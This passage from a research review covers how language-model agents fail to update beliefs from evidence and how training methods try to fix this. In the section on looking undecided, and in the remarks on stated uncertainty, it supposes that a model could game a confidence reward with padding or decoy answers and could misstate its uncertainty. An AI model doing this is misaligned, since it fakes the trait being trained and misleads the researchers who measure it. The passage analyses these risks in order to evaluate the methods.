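In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) more directly address the failure to use evidence. They studied agents in text simulations. In one simulation of household tasks, an agent might see a knife on a table and then write that it still needs to find one. They collected 100 such cases and measured the agent's belief with yes-or-no questions. Before the action that preceded the mistaken statement, the agent leaned neither way. After the action but before its result, the agent held a strong, wrong belief, which the result corrected only slightly.

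The researchers call this belief inertia. When they added a description of the true situation to the agent's history, its beliefs became correct and it succeeded more often. They chose cases in which the agent had ignored a result, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such cases are.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update, trains the agent to write three things before each action: what it expected the last action to do, whether the result matched, and what it now believes. They tested it with two small models, three training methods and three simulations, each with familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Success rates rose in all 36 comparisons, by 1.5 to 31.6 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-3B trained with GRPO, success on unfamiliar household tasks rose from 70.8% to 79.1%. Prompting DeepSeek-V3.2 with ReAct to follow the same three steps, without training, raised success rates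 by only 0.7 to 3.1 points.

The model can already see the result when it writes what it expected, so it could adjust the expectation to match and report no surprise. The method also replaces the full history with a short written summary. This may help by itself, because it removes old reasoning that the agent would otherwise continue.

Training that rewards consistency with the history could make premature commitment worse, because the right step after an early mistake may contradict what the agent has already written. *PAIR* (2026) includes test cases where a step fits a sound history but does nothing useful, and others where a step is correct but contradicts a history that contains an error. A reward that is higher for the first kind of step would teach an agent to defend its mistakes.

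### Could a model learn to look undecided?

Any of these rewards could teach a model to score well without changing how it decides. With progressive confidence shaping, a model that already knows the answer could begin with padding or a decoy answer, so that answers forced early in its reasoning are wrong, and give the right answer later. Its measured confidence would rise even though the early reasoning played no part in the decision.

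Gai and colleagues report that the average premature confidence score fell after training, from −0.018 to −0.298 on the harder Countdown problems. This drop alone doesn't show that the model learned to keep its answer open, because the training directly rewarded lower scores. Higher accuracy would also lower the average, since responses that never approach the correct answer score 0. The gains in accuracy are better evidence of a real change, as padding alone would not solve more problems. But the researchers did not test whether a trained model still looked undecided when they forced answers with different wording or read its hidden states.

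An agent's stated uncertainty can also differ from how it acts. After the training by Sin and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-4B sometimes listed only one possible answer in the games. On those turns, it gave an answer 66% of the time when the evidence had settled the question and 32% of the time when it had not. Its actions therefore reflected some uncertainty that its list left out. A model could also do the reverse and list several answers after settling on one, so listing more answers is weak evidence that a model is keeping its answer open.

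The largest model trained in these studies had 14 billion parameters, so the effect on leading commercial models is unknown. The tasks were short and tightly defined, with at most 20 turns in 20 Questions and 35 moves in the visual puzzles, and none involved open-ended research across many documents. Most of the methods also need a known correct answer or a simulator that can calculate what the evidence supports. A water company investigating a new complaint has neither, so an agent would have to learn from artificial tasks to keep its answer open, then do the same in real investigations.
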